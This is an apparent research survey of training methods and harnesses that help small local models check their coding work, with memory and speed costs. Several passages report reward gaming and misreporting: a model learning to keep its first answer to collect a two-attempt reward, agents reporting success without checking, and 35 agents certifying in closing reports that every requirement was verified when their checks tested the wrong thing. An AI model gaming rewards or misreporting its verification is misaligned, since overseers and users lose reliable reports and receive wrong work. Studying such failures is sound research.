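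This method doesn't target checking specifically. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind student-conditioned distillation, targeted it more directly. They had Qwen3.5-4B attempt 200 programming tasks and counted the times it failed to act on information it already had, for instance by ignoring an error message or making an edit without properly testing it.

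The teacher is a copy of the student model that receives reminders. After a failed run, one reminder draws on the final test results and applies to the whole run. Others apply to a single decision, such as the one right after an error message the student overlooked. The student never sees the reminders, but training moves its output probabilities toward the teacher's. In effect, the student learns to act as it would have if someone had pointed out the problem. When a run succeeds, the student trains on its own actions.

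Qwen3.5-4B's average score on three software benchmarks rose by 11.3 points, and its overlooked-information errors fell from 446 to 222. The reminders account for only part of this improvement, because both figures compare the finished model with the original and so include the effects of earlier training on 8,000 successful coding runs and 2,000 examples of following reminders. Still, a model a seventh the size of Qwen3.6-27B made half as many errors of a kind that better checking should prevent.

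Student models can learn their teacher's mistakes. *RE-0* (2026), which trains models that write programs to control robots, tests each of the teacher's corrections and trains only on those that help. Student-conditioned distillation requires only that the whole run succeed, so the student also learns any useless checks in a successful run.

### Rewarding the result

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks that a program can grade, without a teacher. The model attempts a task, and the program compares its answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

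In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares them with one another. If attempt j earns reward rⱼ, its advantage is

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change.

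If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A weak model therefore can't learn directly from tasks it never solves.

Training that rewards only the final result teaches checking indirectly. The model becomes more likely to repeat a pointless check if the attempt succeeded, and less likely to repeat a good one if the attempt failed. Over thousands of attempts, useful checks should appear more often among the successes, but this is a weaker signal than a teacher's demonstration of what to test.

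The grading program can also be wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports on tasks where all four of an agent's attempts failed. Some of these tasks were hard, but in others the grader rejected correct answers. Most often, the reference solution and the grader contained the same mistake, so the reference passed and every correct answer failed. Training on such a task would at best teach a model nothing, and could reward it for finding the mistaken answer.

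### Why some models learn to check more easily

Reinforcement learning makes a model's existing behaviours more or less frequent, so it can't strengthen checking in a model that never checks its work. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that this explains a large difference between two models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B.

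A Qwen model and a Llama model were both trained to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The two models started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. The training made these habits more common in Qwen, but Llama hardly developed them. The larger 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 also seldom abandoned a failing approach, so size alone did not produce these habits.

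Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by training Llama on worked examples that contained them before applying reinforcement learning. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked just as well, provided they showed the right habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help, so the benefit didn't come from writing more.

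They also trained Llama more generally in these habits, using 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for checking and similar behaviour, a tiny amount by the standards of pre-training. This too was enough for Llama to match Qwen. A similar amount of mathematics without the habits brought little improvement.

Countdown is a narrow test, because a player can check any proposed solution with a little arithmetic. But the result fits Tsui's finding that a few thousand examples of self-correction removed most of an 8-billion-parameter model's blind spot. It also suggests that a developer whose small model rarely checks its work can fix this with little extra training. By 2026 the small Qwen models that Luo and colleagues tested checked nearly all their candidates, so they no longer had this problem.

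### Rewarding the correction

A model that can check its work may still learn not to. Kumar and colleagues gave a model two attempts at each problem and rewarded it only for the second. They hoped it would learn to correct its first answer, but it learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. That strategy earns as much reward in training as real correction, and it is easier to learn.

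Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model trains to improve its second answer while a penalty keeps its first answers close to what they were before. This preserves a supply of mistakes to correct. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus

b = α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a bonus of 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. Repeating an answer earns no bonus, even if it is right.

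Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected. After training with SCoRe, it solved 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Second attempts improved mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did this on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

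Kumar and colleagues used a different Gemini model for short programs, and its second attempts scored 12.2 points higher than its first. Neither model could run code or consult any other outside evidence between attempts. These were among the first clear gains from self-correction without outside feedback, a year after Huang and colleagues had found that it didn't work.

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, early 2025) trained open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to alternate between solving a problem and verifying the answer. The model tries again if it judges its answer incorrect and stops if it judges it correct.

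Training begins with a few thousand examples built from each model's own wrong answers. The loss covers the verdicts and the final correct solution but not the wrong attempts, much as Luo and colleagues leave the student's part out of their loss. Reinforcement learning follows, and in one version each verdict gets its own reward, +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't, so a correct check is rewarded even when the final answer is wrong.

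After practising on its own errors, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% on a set of competition problems. The same model reached 80.2% after ordinary distillation from a larger reasoning model on a similar number of examples. This suggests that a small model could do about as well without a stronger model's solutions to copy.

### Learning to solve and learning to check

Developers would not need methods like these if models learned to check their work just by getting better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. Both copies received 1,000 steps of GRPO training. The judging copy saw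 equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

All the models then judged a common set of solutions by another model, which avoids the problem of each model checking only its own errors:

| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
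| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems left the smallest model's judgement unchanged and made the middle one's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving doesn't bring a matching improvement in checking. This holds for the two smaller models, but the 7B model's judgement improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to check. All three are much smaller than the best local models of 2026, so the separation between solving and checking may matter less for those.

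Training models only to check solutions also made them better at solving problems. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the three checking copies scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve. The 7B checking copy also used about a quarter as many tokens per problem. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better-timed checks, which let the model avoid long stretches of rechecking that change nothing.

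Alternating between training on solving and training on checking worked best, raising the averages to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. Mixing the two within each step worked less well. The improvements over training on solving alone are small, between 0.9 and 2.5 points, and the study covers only mathematics. Its main lesson for local models is that developers can train checking separately without sacrificing other abilities.

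### When training weakens the checks

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a more worrying effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After initial training on worked examples, separate copies of the model were trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, science, following instructions or agent tasks, and another copy was trained on all five together. Each copy then judged its own solutions, once from the final answer alone and once from the full chain of reasoning. The table gives average scores across four benchmarks.

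| Reinforcement learning on | Judging the final answer | Judging the full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Following instructions | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Agent tasks | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five together | 73.9 | 58.1 |

All the copies became better at judging final answers. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, part of this improvement may not reflect better judgment, because a model that solves 80% of the problems can score 80% by approving all its answers. Most copies also became worse at following their own reasoning step by step, even though they solved more problems.

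The copy trained on agent tasks was the exception. It was trained on about 10,000 office-assistant tasks in which it called tools over several turns and had to respond to the results. None of these were mathematics or programming problems, yet this copy became the best at checking its reasoning in both subjects. Practice in judging whether a result makes sense seems to have carried over.

Training on all five areas together lowered the average score for checking reasoning to 58.1. The score fell from 72.3 to 27.5 on following instructions and from 73.4 to 42.6 on science, but only from 91.8 to 86.2 on mathematics. A developer looking at ordinary benchmarks would not have noticed the drop, because the jointly trained model solved about as many problems as a model that combined five separately trained specialists. Joint training also needed only 58% as much computing time, which gives developers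 a reason to choose it. The models that combined specialists kept most of their ability to check reasoning, with scores of 81 to 82.

This evidence comes from one small model, and each copy judged its own solutions, so some had harder errors to find than others. Judging a chain of reasoning also differs from running a test and acting on the result. But the gain from agent training is encouraging for local models, because their developers now train them heavily as agents for commercial reasons. Better checking could be a by-product, unless other parts of the training undo it.

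### A model that writes its own tasks

One developer claims much larger gains from reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Ornith (2026) says its open-weight Ornith-1.5-35B, released in August, scores 68.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token and is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Ornith reports scores of 51.7 for Muse Glimmer, 43.4 for Gemma 4 31B, and 47.0 for its own 9-billion-parameter model, which has a compressed version for phones.

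Ornith trains its models on tasks they write themselves. The model proposes a task, builds the instructions and tools for approaching it, and then attempts it several times. A proposed task earns the reward

R = V × D × N

where V measures whether the task is valid and its grading reliable, D whether the difficulty is right, and N whether it differs from earlier tasks. Because the three are multiplied, a task with an unreliable grader earns nothing, however novel it is.

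The difficulty term is

D = exp(−(p − p*)² / 2σ²)

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, p* is a target of 0.2 and σ sets how quickly the reward falls away from it. The low target makes sense given how GRPO works. With eight independent attempts at a task that the model solves 20% of the time, the chance that all fail is about 17%. For a task it solves 2% of the time, the chance is about 85%, and most groups of attempts would teach it nothing. As the model improves, old tasks become too easy and earn less, which pushes it to propose harder ones.

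The validity term may be the most relevant to checking. It rewards the model for setting up grading that passes solutions likely to be right and fails those that are clearly wrong. This is close to the test-writing skill that Hamdi and colleagues measured, but Ornith's overall benchmark scores can't show whether its models have improved at it.

Ornith's scores are not directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues. Ornith lists GLM-5.2 at 82.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 85.0, which is 4 and 7.5 points higher than Luo and colleagues measured, so its test conditions were probably more favourable. It is fairer to compare each local model with GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. Ornith-1.5-35B trails GLM-5.2 by 14 points in Ornith's tests, and Qwen3.5-27B, after student-conditioned distillation, trails it by 15 in those of Luo and colleagues. If Ornith's figures are accurate, two very different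 kinds of training have brought local models about equally close to GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model of mid-2026.

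## Checks supplied by the software around the model

A harness can make any model run checks before it reports a task as done. Anyone can copy such software as soon as its developers publish it, so local models can run these checks without better weights, but the benefit is harder to copy. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) put a strong closed model and a local model in the same harness, which gave each model the results of tests it had written. The closed model solved more tasks than it did without the tests, while the local model solved fewer.

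### Blocking the "done" message

The simplest harness checks don't require a model to review the work. The harness can compile the program, run the project's existing tests, or run a linter, which looks for likely mistakes in code without executing it. If the agent reports that it has finished but a check fails, the harness makes the agent continue working.

Wang and Huang (2026) built Mingbird, a harness of this kind for models with 1 to 9 billion parameters running on a consumer graphics card. They report that such models stop while files are still missing, repeat one action until their budget runs out, and report success without checking. According to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), Mingbird runs six checks when the model signals that it has finished. They include checks that the agent did some work, that it completed its plan, and that the files it reported creating exist.

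Mingbird scored 0.886 in Wang and Huang's main comparison, against 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 for three other open harnesses. That is a large difference for software alone, but the comparison doesn't show how much the completion checks contribute. Mingbird has at least 18 mechanisms, and some of them manage the model's context and time. Checking that a file exists is also better at catching unfinished work than wrong work.

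A rule that only requires a check helps larger local models less, since they nearly always check without being told to. Their main weaknesses in the tests by Luo and colleagues were missed errors and failed repairs, so a harness has to reduce at least one of these to help them much.

Users of local models can easily switch harnesses. In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka runs Qwen3.6 in Alibaba's Qwen-Code and lists Claude Code, Codex and Cline as alternatives. Raschka prefers Qwen-Code partly because Alibaba has optimised its models for that harness. A harness built for a frontier model may therefore suit a local model less well.

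### A test-and-repair loop

The ExecCritic harness uses a more demanding loop, in which the model writes a test in one session and repairs the program in another. Tao and colleagues ran it with the local model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified.

Both sessions start with the bug report and the faulty code. The test-writing session produces a test, the command that runs it, and a description of the behaviour the test should check. The harness runs the test on the unrepaired code, where it should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. The model gets five attempts to write a test that fails as it should. If it can't, the harness skips the loop and submits the repair session's first patch (its proposed change to the code).

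Otherwise the harness applies the patch to a clean copy of the code, runs the test, and returns the result with a limited amount of the output. If the patch passes, the harness submits it at once. If it fails, the model can revise it up to five times, with 40 turns per revision. The model may also reject the test as wrong and submit a failing patch, and after the fifth revision the harness submits whatever it has. The repair session can't edit the test, so the model can't pass by changing the expected value to match the program.

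To fix one bug in Django, a Python framework for websites, the model had to make a function reject an argument of the wrong type. Its first patch checked the type only when the argument was non-empty, so the function accepted an empty list, and a test that required an error in that case failed. The model then changed the condition to cover every argument that had a value, including an empty list, and the new patch passed.

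The two sessions can still share a misunderstanding, especially when the same model runs both. But the model writes the test without seeing the patch, so it can't copy the patch's assumptions.

### Good tests and bad tests in the same loop

Tao and colleagues varied the source of the tests while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repaired the code. They counted a test as successful if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the project's own fix. The last column gives results for a version of the model they had trained for repair.

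| Who wrote the tests | Successful tests | Bugs fixed, original model | Bugs fixed, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Benchmark's official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The original local model's bug-fix rate was 3.9 percentage points lower with its own tests than with no tests. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose 4.2 points with its own tests, from 81.5% to 85.7%.

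A bad test does harm by rejecting a correct patch, which the model then rewrites to satisfy the test. Suppose a share a of first patches is right, and the loop repairs a share g of the wrong patches and spoils a share b of the right ones. The share of bugs fixed then changes by

(1 − a)g − ab

When 61.2% of first patches are right, spoiling one in ten of them lowers the success rate by 6.1 points, and the loop must repair about 16% of the wrong patches to make up for it. If only 38% of first patches were right, it would need to repair only 6% of the wrong ones. So as local models get better at first attempts, a harness that forces them to follow unreliable tests becomes more likely to do harm.

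### Running the test without the patch

A harness can also filter out some uninformative tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several harness procedures on the same benchmark with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, another model small enough to run locally.

One procedure relied only on prompting the agent to check again. After submitting a patch, the agent received a long, thorough prompt to assume the patch was wrong, work out the correct result from the bug report, run the tests and try unusual inputs. It went through this audit up to three times. With the audits, it fixed 184 of 500 bugs, compared with 189 for a single attempt without them, and took more than four times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The difference of five bugs could be chance, but there is no sign that the audits helped.

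The most successful procedure ran the agent's test twice, once with the patch and once without it. Suppose a function crashes on empty lists, and the agent tests its patch on a list of three items. The test passes, but it would have passed without the patch too, so it is no evidence that the patch works. The harness scored such a patch 0 and moved the search to another part of the code. A patch scored 1.0 if the test failed without it and passed with it, and 1.2 if the project's existing tests also passed and the new test had run the changed lines. Any score of at least 1.0 could end the search.

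This procedure fixed 264 bugs when allowed up to eight combinations of location and repair approach. Making eight ordinary attempts and selecting one fixed 234 bugs and used about twice as many steps. When Mohsin and colleagues left out the run without the patch, the procedure fixed 237, so that run accounts for most of its advantage over ordinary attempts.

ExecCritic also required its tests to fail on the unrepaired code, yet the local model's tests made the results worse there. The results may differ because Mohsin and colleagues' harness could choose among several patches, whereas ExecCritic's kept revising one. Their model also started from a much lower success rate, 38% for a single attempt, so it had fewer correct patches to lose. Neither study separates these explanations.

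Choosing better among the model's patches could fix more bugs. Mohsin and colleagues ran the model with eight different sets of working instructions. For 305 of the bugs, at least one run produced a correct patch. Always choosing a correct patch when there was one would therefore have fixed 41 more bugs than their best procedure, without any improvement in the model's programming.

### Does asking for tests help stronger models?

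*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified by six large models, none of them run locally. GPT-5.2 created new test files on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 created them on 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models that wrote tests more often didn't consistently solve more tasks, but this comparison can't show how writing tests affects a given model.

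Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for four models. They asked two to write new test files and told two others not to.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

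None of the differences is statistically significant. Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so we can't conclude that its tests were useless. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or short commands of their own, so the experiment measures the value of new test files rather than of checking in general.

The test files may have made so little difference because of what they contained. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 statements that printed a value and only five assertions, which fail automatically if a condition is false. A printed value can help an agent understand a program, but the agent must judge whether the value is right. A harness that requires a test file and checks only that it passes could accept a file that tests nothing. Before training, the median test from Mohsin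 and colleagues' local model contained no assertions.

### A reviewer that hasn't read the task

A harness can use a review instead of a test. In *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make this review independent by hiding the bug report from the reviewer. Their system, RETRACE, gives the reviewer the finished patch and part of the record of how the agent made it. The reviewer must then describe the problem that the patch appears to solve. RETRACE judges whether this description and the real report describe the same problem, partly the same one, or different ones.

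Another step reconstructs the agent's reasoning from the bug report without looking at the patch, so that RETRACE can identify whether a mismatch came from a poor diagnosis or from a patch that didn't carry out the plan. The agent gets specific instructions for revision and tries again.

In the basic harness, RETRACE raised the share of bugs fixed from 56.2% to 63.2% for GPT-5 mini and from 75.8% to 79.4% for MiniMax M2.5. Ordinary self-review, in which the model compared its patch with the bug report, lowered the two scores by 1.4 and 1.8 points. The same model wrote and reviewed each patch, so the gain came from how Li and colleagues arranged the review, not from a stronger reviewer.

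This design's advantage is less clear in a second harness, OpenHands. On 120 bugs, RETRACE raised GPT-5 mini's score from 37.5% to 56.7%, but ordinary self-review raised it to 53.3%, so most of the improvement apparently came from having any review at all. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once and tested no local models. A small model may also be poor at inferring a bug report from a patch, so the gains may not carry over to local models.

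Mohsin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a separate checker can help local models. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B to write better tests and better repairs. On 270 bugs held out of training, the original version fixed 31.9% on its own and 36.5% with the trained version as its checker. The trained version fixed 38.5% with the original as its checker and 43.0% when it did both jobs. A home user could in principle download a checker like this and add it to an existing agent, but the largest gain also required improving the model that writes the repairs.

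### What a harness can't supply

A harness can require evidence that an agent's work is correct, but something still has to define what counts as correct. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 35 cases in which agents certified their own work and the official grader disagreed. In every closing report, the agent stated that it had verified each requirement. In three cases, the agent had seen a discrepancy but attributed it to something other than its work, such as a defect in its test. In the other 32, the agent saw no discrepancy because its checks tested the wrong thing. Requiring the agents to repeat the same checks wouldn't have helped.

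Existing tests written by people can be too weak as well. *SWE-ABS* (2026) found that about one in five patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests was wrong. With stricter tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The scores in this section depend on the same benchmark, so many are probably too high. A harness that relies on a project's own tests can accept wrong patches for the same reason.

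Tests written by a model can improve an agent's repairs even when most of the tests are wrong. In *REAgent* (2026), tests that models wrote without special guidance were correct only 13% of the time on average. A more elaborate procedure raised this to between 23% and 46%, and the resulting tests improved the agents' repairs.

A model's ability to repair its mistakes also limits how much checks can help. When Tao and colleagues gave the original Qwen model feedback from the benchmark's official tests, the best feedback the benchmark could provide, its score rose from 61.2% to 69.4%, which means it fixed only about a fifth of the bugs it had at first got wrong. With the same kind of feedback, GPT-5.6 Sol also gained 8.2 points, rising from 81.5% to 89.7%, but it fixed 44% of its remaining bugs. Those were presumably harder on average, because it had already solved more of the easy ones.

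### When a remote model does the checking

A stronger remote model can also check a local model's work. SmallCode, a coding agent for local models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, can pass hard failures to a cloud model, according to ScriptByAI. In the ExecCritic runs with tests by GPT-5.6 Sol, the remote model instead writes one test per bug, and the local model then does all the repairs.

Replacing the original Qwen model's own tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's raised its score from 57.3% to 65.3%. Once Tao and colleagues had trained the local model for both jobs, the remote tests raised the score only from 72.6% to 73.5%, so on this benchmark training removed most of the benefit of a remote checker. A remote checker may still help with harder work, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in writing tests for 88% of bugs and the trained local test writer for 62%.

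We wouldn't count such a mixed set-up as local self-verification. The local model runs the test and repairs the fault, but the remote model writes the test that defines what counts as correct, which is often the hardest part of checking. The user also loses some of the benefits of running a model at home. The remote model needs the bug report and the relevant code to write a useful test, so private code leaves the computer even if this happens only once per task.

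A harness in which one local model does the work and another checks it is harder to classify. The complete system checks its own output locally, although neither model checks its own work. That is enough for someone who wants reliable work without an internet connection. It is weaker evidence that local models have learned to check themselves, because the model that does the work might still accept its own mistakes in a simpler harness.

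## What checking costs on one computer

Checking makes a model write more, and home computers generate text slowly. After Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to check and repair its work, it generated 2.6 times as many tokens on tasks it could already solve. At 30 tokens a second, that takes 23 minutes instead of 9. The speed depends mostly on how much memory the computer has and how fast it can read that memory. Memory became scarce and expensive in 2026.

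### Fitting the model and its context into memory

At 4 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model should take up 13.5 GB and a 35-billion-parameter model 17.5 GB. Actual files are larger because quantization formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some sensitive parameters at higher precision. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide to running Alibaba's newest local model, lists 4-bit versions at 20.5 to 24.7 GB.

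The computer also needs memory for the running context. In the standard design, each attention layer turns every token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer compares the current token with the keys of all earlier ones and mixes their values accordingly. The software stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. This store is the key-value cache, and its size in bytes is

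2 × layers × heads × dimension × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for keys and values, "heads" is the number of key-value pairs each layer makes per token, and "dimension" is the length of each list.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 layers, but only 10 of them keep such a cache, according to its developer, Alibaba's Qwen team. Each of the 10 has 2 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 256 numbers each for every token. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 10 × 2 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 20,480 bytes, so a context of 262,144 tokens needs 5.4 GB. If all 40 layers kept a cache, it would need 21.5 GB, more than the model's weights take up at 4 bits each.

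The other 30 layers use linear attention, which merges each new token into a fixed-size table instead of storing it separately. Based on the dimensions Qwen gives, these tables take up about 31 MB in total, however long the context is. A fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a long text, which is presumably why a quarter of the layers still keep a full cache.

With this design, context takes up much less memory, which was an obstacle for local agents a year ago. Judging by the token counts from Luo and colleagues, their agents began an average turn with about 22,000 tokens of context. Under the assumptions Epoch AI used in August 2025, 20,000 tokens filled about 15 GiB of a graphics card's memory. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 22,000 tokens fill less than half a gigabyte.

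### How memory bandwidth limits speed

For each token it generates, a model's active parameters must travel from memory to the processor. When one person runs one agent, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read each second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 reads about 1,790 GB a second. Apple's M5 Ultra, a chip for its Mac Studio desktop, reads 1,200 GB a second, according to Brecher, in *Apple enthüllt Mac Studio mit Apple M5 Ultra*. The table gives the resulting caps for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and for a mixture of experts.

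| Model at 4 bits | Weights read per token | Cap on an RTX 5090 | Cap on an M5 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B dense | 13.5 GB | 133 tokens/s | 89 tokens/s |
| 35B with 3B active | 1.5 GB | 1,190 tokens/s | 800 tokens/s |

The 35B model needs more memory than the dense one, but its speed cap is nine times as high. Both models run slower than their caps because the processor never reaches its full bandwidth. The shortfall is larger for the 35B model because the processor also has to choose experts and start many small calculations for every token, and these fixed delays take up a larger share of the time when there is less data to read.

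The processor also has to read the key-value cache. After 100,000 tokens, the cache of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B holds about 2 GB, which is more than its active weights. Reading both lowers the cap on the RTX 5090 from 1,190 to about 500 tokens a second.

Cloud servers process many users' requests together, so reading the weights once yields a token for each user. A home user running a single agent gets only one token per reading, so long chains of reasoning and checking take comparatively more machine time at home. Running several attempts in parallel gives a home user some of the same benefit.

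The caps assume that the whole model fits in fast memory. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles ran two Qwen3.6 models on a gaming laptop whose graphics chip has 16 GB of memory. Neither model fit, so part of each stayed in the laptop's ordinary memory, which is much slower. The 35B model generated 35 to 40 tokens a second, but the dense 27B model generated only about 4.5, which Sagrista Selles calls "borderline unusable".

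Even a small overflow from the graphics card into ordinary memory slows generation a lot. Suppose 10 GB of the dense model is on a card that reads 900 GB a second, and the other 3.5 GB is in ordinary memory that reads 90 GB a second. Reading the first part takes 11 milliseconds per token and the second takes 39, so the model can generate at most about 20 tokens a second. If everything fit on the card, the limit would be 67.

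The effect also appears on Apple's cheaper machines. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) quotes about 17 tokens a second for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a basic M4 Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. That chip reads memory at 120 GB a second, which would allow 80 tokens a second with 4-bit weights. But those weights don't fit in 16 GB, so the computer probably has to fetch some of them from its drive.

### The price of a check in minutes

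Luo and colleagues measured how much text their agents processed before and after training. For a fair comparison, they used only tasks that all three versions of a model had solved at least once, which left 43 tasks for the 27B model and 39 for the 35B model. The harness resends the whole context to the model at every turn, and the input column includes it each time.

| Student | Training | Turns | Input tokens | Generated tokens |
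|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | None added | 23.9 | 528,000 | 16,200 |
| | Whole-run | 14.9 | 309,000 | 35,900 |
| | Student-conditioned | 17.9 | 397,000 | 42,200 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None added | 24.7 | 530,000 | 12,000 |
| | Whole-run | 18.9 | 478,000 | 48,800 |
| | Student-conditioned | 21.8 | 492,000 | 48,400 |

At 30 tokens a second, the 27B model takes 9 minutes to generate its text before student-conditioned training and 23 minutes after. At 9 tokens a second, it takes 30 and 78 minutes. At the speed Sagrista Selles got from the dense model, it would take an hour before training and more than two and a half hours after. The 35B model on the same laptop would take 5 to 6 minutes before and 20 to 23 after, so a home user may prefer it even though it solves fewer tasks.

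Training also reduced the number of turns, and so the amount of context the model had to reread. Luo and colleagues add input and generated tokens together, and this total fell by 19% for the 27B model. But the total counts both kinds of token equally, and a computer processes input much faster than it generates text because it can handle many input tokens each time it reads the weights.

If G is the number of generated tokens, I the number of input tokens, and g and r the speeds at which the computer generates and reads them, the time for a task is

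T = G/g + I/r

Student-conditioned training makes the 27B model generate 25,900 more tokens and process 131,600 fewer input tokens. This saves time only if the computer processes input less than about five times as fast as it generates output, and graphics cards usually process input far faster than that. At 30 generated and 1,000 input tokens a second, the task takes 18 minutes before training and 30 after. The extra generation adds about 14 minutes, and the reduced input saves about 2. The saving is even smaller if the software keeps the key-value cache between turns and processes only the new text.

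Most of the extra text probably doesn't come from checking. Whole-run distillation, which doesn't focus on checks, raised the 27B model's output from 16,200 to 35,900 tokens, and student-conditioned training added only 6,300 more. For the 35B model, student-conditioned training produced slightly less text than whole-run distillation. The agents also took fewer turns and wrote more in each one, as we would expect if they had picked up their teacher's habit of reasoning at length.

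A teacher that reasons more briefly might therefore teach a model to make the same checks with fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues' experiment in mathematics is somewhat encouraging because their 7-billion-parameter model used far fewer tokens after learning to check than after learning to solve.

For Qwen3.5-27B, student-conditioned training was clearly a better use of time than more attempts with the original model. The original model solved 56.2% of tasks at least once in three attempts. The trained model solved 63.3% in a single attempt and generated less text than three of the original attempts would have (42,200 tokens against about 48,700).

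The other two students did about as well with three attempts before training as with one attempt after it, scoring 37.1% against 36.3% for the 9B model and 50.6% against 49.8% for the 35B model. The three attempts would also have used less text, but the token counts come only from successful runs, and failed attempts may be longer. The scores for three attempts also assume that someone always picks out a correct solution when there is one, which is difficult without a reliable check.

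### Getting more from the same memory

Multi-token prediction speeds up generation without faster memory. A small extra component proposes the next few tokens, and the full model compares them with its own predictions in a single pass. It accepts the proposals up to the first mismatch and adds one token of its own, so one reading of the weights can produce several tokens. If each of n proposals matches with probability a, a pass yields on average

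1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ = (1 − aⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With three proposed tokens and an 80% chance that each one matches, the model produces an average of 2.95 tokens per pass. This would raise the dense model's cap on the RTX 5090 from 133 to about 390 tokens a second, before accounting for the time needed to make the proposals. A mixture of experts gains less because the proposed tokens may go to different experts, and the processor has to read all of those experts.

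Qwen trained both Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, to predict several tokens at a time. The component that does this takes up 0.5 to 1.7 GB in the newer model. Unsloth notes that llama.cpp, a popular program for running local models, loads the component only if the user changes a setting.

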